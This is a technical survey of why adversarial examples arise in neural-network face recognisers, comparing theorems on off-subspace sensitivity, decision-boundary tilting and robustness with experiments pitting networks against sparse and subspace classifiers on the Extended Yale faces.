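Pictures of one face under changing light lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace of image space. A recogniser also scores pictures outside this subspace, although its training photographs don't determine what those scores should be. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that a two-layer ReLU network remains sensitive to changes in directions outside the subspace containing its training data, because its weights start at random values.

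Write P for the linear subspace that the training images span. Every perturbation z splits in exactly one way into a part within P and a part perpendicular to it:

z = z_P + z_⊥.

In an on-subspace perturbation, the perpendicular part is zero, so an altered training image is still a weighted sum of training images. Moving a lamp causes nearly this kind of change. In an off-subspace perturbation, the part within P is zero. For example, the shadow-free pictures of the three-facet object all satisfy x₂ + x₃ = 1.6 x₁, so the perpendicular direction is (1.6, −1, −1). An edit in that direction brightens the middle facet, darkens both side facets, and moves the picture away from every shadow-free picture.

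### Decision boundaries close to the data

A classifier divides image space into regions, one for each label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples exist when this boundary runs close to the data. They worked out the mathematics for linear classifiers, which label a picture x by the sign of w · x, where w is a list of weights.

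A small example shows how the boundary can end up close to the data. Suppose each picture is a pair of numbers, with pictures of one person near (1, 0) and those of another near (−1, 0), and the second number is never more than 0.01 from zero. The weights (1, 0) separate the two people, and an attacker has to move the picture (1, 0) a distance of 1 to reach the boundary. The weights (1, 20) also classify every picture correctly, because the second number changes the score by at most 0.2. But their boundary is tilted and passes within 1/√401, or about 0.05, of the same picture. To reach it by the shortest path, the attacker moves the picture almost entirely in the direction in which the data hardly vary.

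Tanay and Griffin found that the tilt depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. Their classifier came close to one that picks the class whose average picture is nearer to the input when the penalty was strong, and overfitted the training data by tilting when it was weak.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) extends the idea to deep networks and to data on a manifold, a curved surface with few dimensions. In this account, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the manifold and then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary is then roughly perpendicular to the manifold, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise rather than like the other class.

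To test this, they estimated the manifold around each picture with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and rebuilds it. They then ran PGD with steps in any direction, with steps only along the manifold, and with steps only perpendicular to it. Perpendicular attacks needed perturbations 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks along the manifold needed much longer perturbations.

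| Images | Values per image (n) | Manifold dimensions (k) | Length along the manifold, relative to unrestricted | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column gives the ratio expected if the score's gradient pointed in a random direction. A random direction has only about √(k/n) of its length within k chosen dimensions out of n, so an attack confined to those dimensions has to move the input √(n/k) times as far. The measured ratios are similar to the expected ones, except for digits, where the measured ratio is much lower. The experiment therefore does not show that networks depend on off-manifold directions more than they would by chance. It is consistent with a gradient that is nearly random relative to the data,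 which Melamed and colleagues gave a reason to expect.

### Weights that training never changes

They studied a network with a single hidden layer of m units:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(wᵢ · x, 0).

Unit i multiplies the d pixel values by its weights wᵢ, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. A unit is active if its total is positive. The network's output N(x) is the sum of these results weighted by uᵢ, and its sign gives the label, which might stand for one of two people. Before training, each entry of wᵢ is a random number with mean zero and variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each uᵢ is randomly set to 1/√m or −1/√m, and Melamed and colleagues keep it fixed during training.

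Training lowers the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yN(x))), where y is the correct label, +1 or −1. To do so, gradient descent needs to know how the output responds to the weights of each unit:

∂N/∂wᵢ = uᵢ x if unit i is active, and 0 if it is not.

Each training step therefore adds a weighted sum of training images to wᵢ. This sum lies in P because all the training images do, so ŵᵢ, the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P, keeps its random starting value throughout training.

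Suppose a camera takes two-pixel pictures, and the second pixel is black in every training picture. Training might change a unit's weights from (0.4, −0.7) to (3, −0.7). The −0.7 has no effect during training because it always multiplies zero, but it affects the unit's output when an attacker brightens the second pixel.

The gradient of the output with respect to the picture shows how strong this effect is. At a picture x₀ in P, the perpendicular part of the gradient is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active units. The frozen parts have no influence on which units are active, because x₀ has no perpendicular component for them to multiply. The sum therefore consists of k independent random vectors, where k is the number of active units. If ℓ is the number of dimensions perpendicular to P, its expected squared length is kℓ/(md). Theorem 4.1 turns this into a guarantee. With a probability of at least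 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights, the length of the perpendicular gradient is at least

√( kℓ / (2md) ).

The fraction k/m is the share of active units, and ℓ/d is the share of dimensions that the data leave unused. The guaranteed gradient is larger when the data fill fewer dimensions. The theorem holds for any number and arrangement of training images within P, and it also covers images in P that the network was not trained on.

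A large gradient does not prove that a small change can flip the label, because the slope might level off a short distance away. Theorem 5.1 deals with this by constructing a perturbation. For a picture with a positive output, it is

z = α ( Σ ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ < 0 − Σ ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ > 0 ),

where α is a positive number that sets the length. In a space of many dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The product of z with a unit's weights therefore depends mostly on that unit's own term in the sum. Adding z raises the total of every unit that pushes the output down, and lowers the total of every unit that pushes it up. If the network satisfies

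ℓ ≥ 32 (m − 1) log(m²d),

then z flips the label with a probability of at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + d^(−1/2)), and its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ).

Here k′ is the number of active units that push against the current label. The sign of z is reversed for a picture with a negative output. Apart from its sign and length, the pattern is the same for every picture in P, so an attacker who knows the weights needs to compute it only once.

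### A face-sized case

An aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels has d = 12,544. Take 38 people in a fixed frontal pose, the number in the Extended Yale Face Database B. If each person's pictures fill nine dimensions, together they span at most 38 × 9 = 342, which leaves ℓ = 12,202 dimensions unused. Training can change the first-layer weights in fewer than 3% of all dimensions. If half the units are active, the gradient bound is

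√( 0.5 × 12,202 / (2 × 12,544) ) ≈ 0.49.

The probability that the random starting weights violate this bound is below e^(−762), and the expected gradient is higher still, at about 0.70.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation with a typical change of 8/255 per pixel has a length of 112 × 8/255, or about 3.5. A perturbation of this length along a perpendicular gradient of 0.49 changes the output by about 1.7, provided the slope stays constant. Random noise of the same length typically changes the output by only about 0.016, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to the gradient. A change of 1.7 can flip the label of a picture whose output is 1.5. If training has raised the output to 5, where the logistic loss is about 0.007, the attacker needs a perturbation about three times as long.

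Theorem 5.1 gives much less at this size. With 25 hidden units, the right-hand side of its width condition is 12,192, just below the 12,202 available. With 26 units it is 12,763, so the theorem no longer applies. Practical networks have hundreds or thousands of units in a layer, so the theorem does not cover them. Even with 25 units, if a quarter of them are active and push against the label, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 46 times the output. A uniformly mid-grey picture has a length of 56, so at an output of 1 the theorem allows a perturbation almost as long as the picture. The bound becomes useful for much larger images, because the length of a picture grows with √d while the bound depends mainly on the output.

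Melamed and colleagues call the width condition a technical limitation of their proof, and a rough calculation is consistent with this. The product of a unit's frozen part with itself is about ℓ/d, or 0.97. Its combined product with all the other units' frozen parts is typically about √(ℓm)/d, which is 0.04 for 25 units and 0.20 for 512. The perturbation would therefore probably work in much wider networks too, but the proof needs a large safety margin to cover every unit at once.

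### Small starting weights and weight decay

Since the sensitivity comes from the random starting weights, making them smaller reduces it. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of β, the perpendicular gradient is, with the same high probability, at most

β √( 2kℓ/m ).

The standard choice is β = 1/√d. Reducing β to 1/(d√2) lowers the bound to 1/√d. In the face-sized case, the gradient falls from at least 0.49 to at most 0.009.

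L2 regularisation, also called weight decay in this setting, has the same effect more gradually. It adds (λ/2) Σ‖wᵢ‖² to the loss, so each training step with step size η multiplies the frozen parts by 1 − ηλ. For example, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the frozen parts halve about every 14,000 steps, and the perpendicular gradient drops below 0.009 after roughly 101,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. When they shrank the first layer's starting weights, off-subspace and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, but on-subspace attacks were almost as easy as before. Weight decay or small starting weights may therefore help against an attacker who edits pixels, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to help against one who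 changes the lighting.

### Data with a faint pattern outside the subspace

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that frozen weights cannot be the main cause of adversarial examples. If training continues towards convergence, the weights that fit the data grow without limit while the frozen ones keep their size, so the frozen weights' relative influence shrinks towards zero. The bound in Theorem 5.1 is compatible with this, because the perturbation gets longer as the output grows. However, this growth is very slow, because the training steps shrink exponentially as the outputs rise. Haldar and colleagues accept that frozen weights still have some effect in any finite training run.

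They proposed a different cause and proved that it persists after training converges. In their model, the useful signal has r dimensions (the intrinsic dimension) and the picture has d (the ambient dimension). The data form clusters, and all the pictures in a cluster share a small random offset, as if every photograph of one person carried the same faint watermark. The offset has components outside the r-dimensional signal space, so training does change the weights there. For pictures in one cluster, these weights multiply the same offset, so they add the same constant to a unit's total. The network classifies well, but an attacker can weaken the offsets of one class and add those of the other.

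Haldar and colleagues proved that such an off-subspace perturbation exists with high probability and gave an upper bound on its size. With the number and balance of the clusters held fixed, the largest change to any pixel is at most of the order of

r √(log ℓ) / (ℓτ),

where ℓ = d − r is the gap between the two dimensions and τ is the typical size of the offset at one pixel. If the offset's total length stays comparable to that of the signal as the picture grows, the bound tends to zero. The bound on the overall length of the perturbation only falls to a constant level, and for large gaps the corresponding bound for on-subspace attacks is similar or slightly smaller. The advantage of off-subspace attacks in this theory is that the attacker can spread a change of fixed length over more pixels, so that each one changes less.

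In simulations with a 100-dimensional signal, the share of an unrestricted attack that lay within the signal space fell as the ambient dimension rose. Small starting weights and weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust, though they helped more in the model of Melamed and colleagues. The difference comes from the data. Weight decay erases weights that never affect the loss, but the watermark weights do affect it, so training keeps restoring them.

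Haldar and colleagues also tested convolutional networks. When they added grey borders to handwritten digits, which gives each picture more pixels but no more information, smaller perturbations caused errors. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The number of values per picture rose from 12,288 to 307,200, but estimates of the intrinsic dimension hardly changed between sizes. These estimates ranged from 12 to about 31, depending on the method. With the same limit on how much each pixel could change, the networks made more errors on the larger pictures.

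This test does not isolate the dimension gap, because a larger photograph also contains finer detail and a filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of it. In an earlier test, Tanay and Griffin enlarged digits from 28 to 200 pixels across, added a little noise, and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. The perturbations needed to fool the two classifiers looked equally strong. Extra pixels therefore do not weaken every classifier. They allow training to rely more on directions that carry little information, but whether it does so depends on the classifier and its regularisation.

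### When a robust classifier can exist

These theorems describe what ordinary training produces. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked instead whether any robust classifier exists for a given kind of data. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if an attacker who can change each picture by a distance of up to ε causes errors on at most a fraction δ of pictures. They scale all the pictures to fit in a ball of radius 1.

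They proved that a robust classifier requires concentrated data. If an (ε, δ)-robust classifier exists, then for at least one class, all but a share of at most δ of the pictures must fit into a volume of at most C e^(−nε), where n is the number of pixels and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because a robustly classified picture must be at least ε away from the boundary of its region, and most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its surface. For example, when a ball of radius 1 in 12,544 dimensions shrinks to radius 0.99, it keeps only 0.99¹²⁵⁴⁴ of its volume, which is less than one part in 10⁵⁴. Almost every point in the original ball is therefore too close to the surface, so a class can be robustly classified only if its pictures occupy a tiny fraction of the available space.

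Concentration alone is not enough, since two classes might be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore define strong concentration. Each class must have its own small set containing all but a share δ of its pictures, and at most a share γ of its pictures may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. If both conditions hold, an (ε, δ + γ)-robust classifier exists. It assigns each class the points within ε of its set and divides up the few places where these zones overlap.

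Faces under changing light have the right general form, but the overlap γ is harder to judge. All the illumination cones meet at the black image, so very dark pictures of different people are close together. The subspaces of people with similar faces lie at small angles to each other, which also brings their pictures closer. The geometry therefore permits robustness for well-lit pictures of people who look different, and the margin depends on who is enrolled.

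For data on a union of linear subspaces, with one subspace for each class, Pal and colleagues constructed a classifier with a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated region can change the answer. They name the grouping of faces under varying illumination as an established use of this model. The classifier tries to rebuild the picture x from a few training images. If the training images are the columns of a matrix S, it chooses the weights c and the remainder e that minimise

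‖c‖₁ + (λ/2) ‖e‖², subject to x = Sc + e.

The norm ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, which favours using few images, and λ sets the penalty on the remainder. An equivalent problem is to find the point v closest to λx that satisfies |sᵢ · v| ≤ 1 for every training image sᵢ. The active training images are those with |sᵢ · v| = 1 at this closest point, and the classifier outputs the most common label among them.

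With two training images, (1, 0) for one person and (0, 1) for the other, the permitted set is a square with sides at −1 and 1. If λ = 5 and x = (0.6, 0.1), then λx = (3, 0.5). The closest point in the square is (1, 0.5), where only the image (1, 0) is active, so the classifier assigns x to the first person. It does the same for every image whose first coordinate is at least 0.2 and whose second is between −0.2 and 0.2. This certified region is a strip that extends infinitely to the right, so some very large changes are provably harmless. In general, the region is a polyhedron whose shape depends on the training images.

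In a test on handwritten digits scaled to length 1, Pal and colleagues searched this region for images that would fool a classifier protected by randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. With perturbations of length 0.4, the smoothed classifier did worse than guessing, while their own classifier still recognised many of the digits. They assume that the training images lie exactly on the subspaces, which real photographs do not, and their experiments did not include faces.

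The two groups of theorems are consistent because one concerns which classifiers exist and the other concerns which classifier gradient descent finds. In the network of Melamed and colleagues, deleting the frozen part of every weight vector after training leaves the output unchanged for every picture in P, because those parts only ever multiplied zero. The deletion also reduces the perpendicular gradient from at least 0.49 to zero. A network with the same size and training accuracy but no off-subspace weakness therefore exists, but both networks have the same training loss, so nothing in that loss moves gradient descent from one to the other. A nearest-subspace classifier has this off-subspace robustness by construction. The robustness gives neither that classifier nor the edited network any protection against changes within P.

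Pal and colleagues note that their theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but does not, in general, give a method for finding it. For faces, the classifier is easy to construct in principle if the subspaces are known, as they are when an operator has enrolled each person under several lamps. Training a network on ordinary photographs does not provide this information about the people it will later compare.

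### From two layers to face recognition networks

Real training sets weaken the assumption that the data leave many dimensions completely unused. Counting nine dimensions per person, 1,394 people would be enough to fill all 12,544 dimensions of an aligned crop. If head pose also varies and each person needs the 100 dimensions that Georghiades and colleagues used to cover the poses they studied, 126 people would be enough. Faces resemble one another, so most of the variation still lies in far fewer dimensions, but the remaining dimensions are rarely completely empty. Similarly, Melamed and colleagues report that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions contain 95% of the variance, with the other 5% spread over the rest.

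In face photographs, this small remainder includes cast shadows, shiny skin, camera noise and slight changes of expression. Training slowly changes the weights in those directions, in ways that depend on whether the remainder helps to separate people. Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting and Haldar and colleagues' watermark model describe this better than a model in which those weights never change. However, the watermark model does not fit faces exactly, because it gives all clusters the same signal directions, whereas each face has its own subspace.

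Convolution is a more serious obstacle to applying the theorem of Melamed and colleagues. In a fully connected layer, each unit has one weight for every pixel, and its updates are sums of whole pictures. A convolutional filter might cover only 3 by 3 pixels, so its updates are sums of small patches with nine values each. Patches from ordinary photographs vary in all nine directions, so training can change the filter's weights in every direction. Off-subspace sensitivity in such a network must have another cause, perhaps the way later layers combine the filters. In their experiments, Shamir and colleagues and Haldar and colleagues both found off-manifold weakness in convolutional networks, which the proof does not cover.

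Melamed and colleagues train only the first layer in their proof. In small experiments, they trained every layer of a five-layer network on seven points along a line, and the boundary again passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. They leave deeper networks, convolutions and curved manifolds as open problems. The theorems concern the sign of a single number, while a face recognition network outputs an embedding, and none of the theorems bounds how far a perturbation can move a similarity score.

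Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards convolutional networks but has not closed this gap. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) is about networks with random weights, as are several earlier results for fully connected networks. Such results can explain why a network is fragile before training, but training may change the property they depend on. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also addresses convolutional architectures, but a result about most networks of a given design may not hold for the weights that training reaches.

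*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses a trained network's weights to calculate, for a given picture, a subspace in which adversarial perturbations should lie. Removing the part of each perturbation within this subspace reduced an attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the part within a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it only to 25.42%. The effective perturbations are therefore concentrated in directions that the network's weights determine, as in the construction of Melamed and colleagues. The experiment does not establish whether those directions lie outside the span of the data, and it tested classification into fixed categories, not open-set recognition.

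## Subspace classifiers and a neural network tested on the same faces

A nearest-subspace classifier picks the enrolled person whose subspace lies closest to a picture. It lacks the random starting weights that make a neural network react to changes outside the span of its training pictures. In *Reverse Engineering ℓₚ attacks*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) compared a neural network with classifiers related to this one on the same attacked photographs of faces, and part of their result follows from geometry.

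### How far an attacker has to move a picture

For person i, let the columns of Qᵢ be perpendicular basis images of length one. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from a picture x to that person's subspace is

dᵢ(x)² = ‖x‖² − ‖Qᵢᵀx‖².

To choose between persons 1 and 2, the classifier needs only the sign of

d₁(x)² − d₂(x)² = ‖Q₂ᵀx‖² − ‖Q₁ᵀx‖².

Adding a perturbation δ perpendicular to both subspaces doesn't change the decision, however large δ is. Q₁ᵀδ and Q₂ᵀδ are zero, so the right-hand side stays the same and both squared distances change by the same amount.

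An attacker therefore has to use directions that the two subspaces contain. The simplest case is two lines through the origin, separated by an angle t of at most 90 degrees. Let a and b be arrows of length one along the lines, and suppose the picture is a. The nearest part of the decision boundary is perpendicular to a − b, and its distance from a is

a · (a − b) / ‖a − b‖ = (1 − cos t) / (2 sin(t/2)) = sin(t/2).

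When the lines are 90 degrees apart, the attacker has to change the picture by 0.71 of its length. At 30 degrees the required change is 0.26, and at 10 degrees it is 0.09. A change of 8/255 in every pixel is about 6% of the length of a uniformly mid-grey picture, so it could cross the boundary only if the lines were less than about 7 degrees apart. The required change is also proportional to the picture's brightness, so an attacker who halves the light on the face needs a perturbation only half as large.

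A simple bound covers subspaces of any dimension. A perturbation of length r can increase the distance to the correct subspace by at most r, and can reduce the distance to any other subspace by at most r. If d₁ is the distance to the correct subspace and d₂ the distance to the nearest other one, the attacker needs

r ≥ (d₂ − d₁) / 2.

For the lines at 30 degrees, the bound is 0.25, slightly below the exact value. It holds against every attacker, and an operator can calculate it for any picture of a known person.

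The classifier is less reliable when two people's subspaces are close. Elhamifar and Vidal (2011), in *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization*, note that this is usual for faces. They measure closeness by the smallest principal angle, the smallest angle between any picture in one subspace and any picture in the other. When this angle is small, shadows and reflections can bring an ordinary photograph close to several subspaces at once, and the classifier may misidentify the person even without an attack.

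The immunity to off-subspace changes holds only if the system's sole task is to choose among enrolled people. A system that also rejects strangers must limit how far a picture can lie from a subspace, and off-subspace changes affect that distance. Suppose a picture of length 1 lies 0.10 from the subspace of the person it shows, and the system rejects anything beyond 0.15. That person can avoid recognition with an off-subspace change of just over 0.05 that moves the picture directly away from the subspace.

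### Rebuilding a face from a few training pictures

Real photographs contain errors that don't fit a subspace, such as cast shadows, shiny spots and sunglasses. Wright, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*, proposed in 2009 to estimate these errors together with the identity. Their method, sparse-representation classification, puts the training pictures of everybody into the columns of one matrix S. For a new picture x, it finds the weights c and the remainder e that minimise

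‖c‖₁ + ‖e‖₁, subject to x = Sc + e.

Pal and colleagues' classifier solves the same problem with a squared penalty on the remainder. The penalty ‖e‖₁ instead favours remainders that are zero in most pixels. The method then computes ‖x − Sᵢcᵢ − e‖ for each person, using that person's pictures Sᵢ and weights cᵢ, and picks the person with the smallest value.

The penalty on e matters because it determines how one altered pixel affects the reconstruction. Suppose a person's only training picture has five pixels, each with a brightness of 0.5, and the new picture is identical except that one pixel is 1. A least-squares fit, which minimises the sum of squared errors, raises the whole reconstruction to 0.6, which is wrong at every pixel. Minimising the sum of absolute errors leaves the reconstruction at 0.5 and assigns all the error to the altered pixel.

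Elhamifar and Vidal changed the penalty on the weights. Pictures of one face under changing light fill about nine dimensions, so a good reconstruction may need many pictures of the same person. They therefore penalised the number of people involved, using a block-sparse method that minimises

Σᵢ ‖cᵢ‖₂ or Σᵢ ‖Sᵢcᵢ‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length. Weights of 3 and 4 on two pictures of one person cost 5 under the first formula. The same weights on pictures of two different people cost 7. The penalty in sparse-representation classification is 7 in both cases.

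Elhamifar and Vidal tested both formulas on the Extended Yale Face Database B, which has 2,414 cropped frontal pictures of 38 people under laboratory lighting. They reduced each picture to 132 numbers and trained on between 9 and 32 pictures of each person. The nearest-subspace classifier made more errors than the sparse methods. They attribute this to the small angles between subspaces, and to the fact that a subspace doesn't show which part of it contains a person's real pictures. With nine training pictures per person, penalising the rebuilt images Sᵢcᵢ gave recognition rates 5% to 10% higher than penalising the weights.

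### Random damage and deliberate damage

Sparse-representation classification became known for tolerating damaged pictures. After Shi and colleagues argued that least squares, a simpler method, was good enough, Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2011) compared the two in *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition*. They trained on Yale database pictures taken in mild light and tested on pictures taken in more extreme light. In some tests they replaced randomly chosen pixels with random values, and in others they covered a contiguous block. The entries are the percentages of pictures identified correctly.

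| Share of pixels altered | Sparse, random pixels | Least squares, random pixels | Sparse, one block | Least squares, one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 30% | 100 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 87.4 |
| 40% | 100 | 96.3 | 90.3 | 76.8 |
| 50% | 100 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 60.9 |
| 60% | 99.3 | 59.4 | – | – |
| 70% | 90.7 | 38.9 | – | – |
| 80% | 37.5 | 15.9 | – | – |

*Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization* (2008) explains the tolerance of random damage geometrically. Because faces look alike, the training faces form a narrow bundle of directions in image space, which the paper calls a "bouquet". A change to a single pixel points along one of the axes of that space, far from the bundle, so the optimisation can separate the face from the damage even when most pixels are wrong. The proof assumes a particular random model of the training pictures, so it makes the result for real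 faces plausible but does not guarantee it.

The method also needs many pixels. *Robust Face Recognition via Block Sparse Bayesian Learning* (2013) reports a test on the same groups of pictures, shrunk to 12 by 10 pixels. With half the pixels corrupted, sparse-representation classification identified 46.37% of the faces, and a block-sparse variant identified 67.25%.

Contiguous damage causes errors at a much smaller share of pixels than scattered damage. Wright and colleagues put the breakdown point at about 30% of the pixels for a block and about 60% for random positions. On another database, AR, the sparse method recognised 87% of people in sunglasses but only 59.5% of people in scarves, which cover more than 40% of the face. Least squares did better on the scarves, at 85%. A version of the sparse method designed for adjacent altered pixels recognised at least 97% in both cases.

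None of these figures measures resistance to an attacker, who chooses both which pixels to alter and what values to give them. If two people have one training picture each, one of them could attack the system by copying their own picture exactly and replacing some of its pixels with the other person's. The result differs from the attacker's picture only in the replaced pixels and from the victim's only in the rest. The method treats these differences as errors, so it prefers the victim once the replaced pixels account for more than half of the total difference between the two pictures. That may take far fewer than half the pixels, because two aligned faces differ strongly in some places and hardly at all in others. By contrast, the same method recognized faces almost perfectly when 60% of the pixels were replaced with random values.

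A digital attack under a per-pixel limit changes nearly every pixel by a small amount, so its remainder e isn't sparse and the reasoning behind the penalty ‖e‖₁ doesn't apply.

### The experiment on the Extended Yale Database

Thaker and colleagues dealt with this by giving the classifier examples of attacks. Their model is

x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a.

The dictionary D_s contains the training pictures, grouped by person. The dictionary D_a contains perturbations computed for those pictures, grouped by person and type of attack. The method searches for a reconstruction that uses few groups from either dictionary. It then subtracts the estimated attack and chooses the person whose pictures best explain the rest.

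The idea relies on the network's units replacing negative totals with zero. Such a network divides image space into regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the pixels plus constants. With 38 outputs, the gradients for all pictures in one region lie in a space of at most 38 dimensions. If a training picture of the same person lies in the same region as the test picture, attacks on training pictures can help to rebuild the attack on the test picture. This argument fits attacks that follow the gradient itself. For the attack with a limit on each pixel, the model is an approximation, because that attack uses only the gradient's signs and taking signs does not generally preserve sums.

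The network had three fully connected layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer, and it correctly identified 96.3% of unaltered test pictures. Thaker and colleagues attacked it using projected gradient descent. In separate attacks, they limited the largest change to any pixel, the length of the whole perturbation, and the sum of the absolute changes. They then tested every method on the resulting pictures. The entries are percentages of correct answers, and "Plain" means a block-sparse classifier without the attack dictionary.

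| Limit on the attack | Network | Plain block-sparse | Block-sparse with attack dictionary | Network, given the plain reconstruction | Network, given the reconstruction with attack dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, 0.02 | 15.1 | 79 | 97 | 2 | 93 |
| Length, 0.75 | 4.2 | 51 | 96 | 2 | 87 |
| Sum of changes, 15 | 53.7 | 81 | 96 | 3 | 93 |
| Average | 24.3 | 70.3 | 96.3 | 2.3 | 91 |

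The plain classifier kept much of its accuracy on perturbations that made the network fail, although it had no information about attacks. This is consistent with the geometry, because a perturbation designed to change the network's output need not bring the picture closer to another person's subspace. Adding the attack dictionary raised the average by 26 points, so the perturbations still interfered with the plain reconstruction. The method identified the type of attack correctly only 55.7% of the time, against 33% for guessing, so it could often identify the person without identifying the attack.

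The network's 2.3% accuracy in the table is no better than guessing among 38 people, which would give 2.6%. Yet the plain classifier had picked the right person for 70.3% of the pictures, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of that person's clean training photographs. If the network had classified the reconstructions as accurately as normal photographs, it would have been right about 0.703 × 0.963 = 68% of the time. The same calculation for the method with the attack dictionary gives 93%, close to the 91% that Thaker and colleagues measured.

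The plain classifier can therefore find the right person without restoring the original picture. It has to fit the perturbation using only face photographs, which can give weights far from those of the clean picture. Some weights may be negative, and the reconstruction may then be an image that no arrangement of lamps could produce. A subspace classifier can still identify the person because it counts every point in a person's subspace equally as that person. The network evidently can misidentify such a reconstruction even though it lies entirely within the span of the training pictures, so the network's weaknesses are not confined to directions outside that span.

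The low figure may have a less interesting cause, however. It was almost the same for all three attacks, although the plain classifier's accuracy ranged from 51% to 81%, which suggests a fault common to all the reconstructions. They may be too dark, for example, because the optimisation penalises large weights. Thaker and colleagues attribute the figure to noise in the model of the data. Testing the network on reconstructions of unattacked faces would help to distinguish these explanations, but their face results for the block-sparse methods include no unattacked pictures. Without these, it is also unclear how many of the plain classifier's errors the attacks caused.

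### Limits of the comparison

Each method received the same perturbed images, so differences in lighting, pose or choice of people can't explain the gap between them. But the attacker had full access to the network and computed every perturbation against it, so the block-sparse classifiers faced only transfer attacks. The experiment shows that the network's adversarial examples are largely specific to the network, but it doesn't measure how small a perturbation would defeat a block-sparse classifier.

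The version with the attack dictionary had a further advantage because its examples came from the same attack families as the test. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Thaker and colleagues added three attacks missing from the dictionary. Against a close relative of projected gradient descent, the dictionary raised accuracy from 59.5% to 74.3%. Against the other two, the plain classifier did slightly better, scoring 89.1% and 88.8%, compared with 87.1% and 87.2% with the dictionary. They did not repeat this test on faces. The strength of one face attack is also uncertain, because they give its pixel limit as 0.02 with the results and as 0.1 in the experimental details.

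The faces suit a subspace method unusually well because they are frontal, closely aligned and lit from many directions, and all 38 people appear in the training set. Wright and colleagues warn that head turns and misalignment break the linear model, and that one training picture per person is not enough. The network is also far from a modern face recogniser. It chooses from a fixed list of names instead of producing an embedding, and its first layer is fully connected, the type of layer the proofs about off-subspace weights cover most directly. A convolutional network trained on millions of faces might fail in other ways.

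### Attacking the subspace classifier itself

An adaptive attack on the nearest-subspace rule is easy to compute. The gradient of d₁² − d₂² with respect to the picture is

2(Q₂Q₂ᵀ − Q₁Q₁ᵀ)x,

so projected gradient descent can increase it directly. The bound (d₂ − d₁)/2 supplies a check from the other side. Against a perturbation of length 0.75, as in the experiment, every correctly identified picture with d₂ − d₁ above 1.5 is safe. The attack gives an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy and the bound gives a lower one.

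Block-sparse classifiers are harder to attack properly because they solve a new optimisation problem for each picture, so the attacker has to calculate how the solution shifts when the pixels change. In Thaker and colleagues' algorithm, groups enter the reconstruction one at a time, so the answer can change abruptly in ways the gradient does not predict. A thorough test would start from many perturbations and also include a search that uses only the classifier's outputs.

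It would also give the attacker the attack dictionary. That dictionary adds directions to the space in which each person's pictures may lie, and adding directions to either of two subspaces can never increase the smallest angle between them. The directions that let the classifier account for a known attack may therefore make it easier to confuse two people.

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) tests a simpler sparse method against an adaptive attack. A linear classifier had to tell the handwritten digit 3 from 7, and a processing step before it kept only 2% of the coefficients that describe each picture. Without this step, the attack reduced accuracy to zero. With it, accuracy was 97.31% when the attacker ignored the step and 94.62% when the attacker took it into account. Sparsity therefore survived an adaptive attack in this case, but the classifier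 was linear and its two classes are much easier to separate than 38 faces.

Attackers may also tamper with the pictures from which a system learns its subspaces. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) analyses how to alter a data set, within a fixed limit, so that principal component analysis returns a subspace as far as possible from the original. The best strategy depends on the limit and on how much the data vary in each direction. In face recognition, an attacker who can alter the stored pictures during enrolment might turn one person's subspace towards another's.

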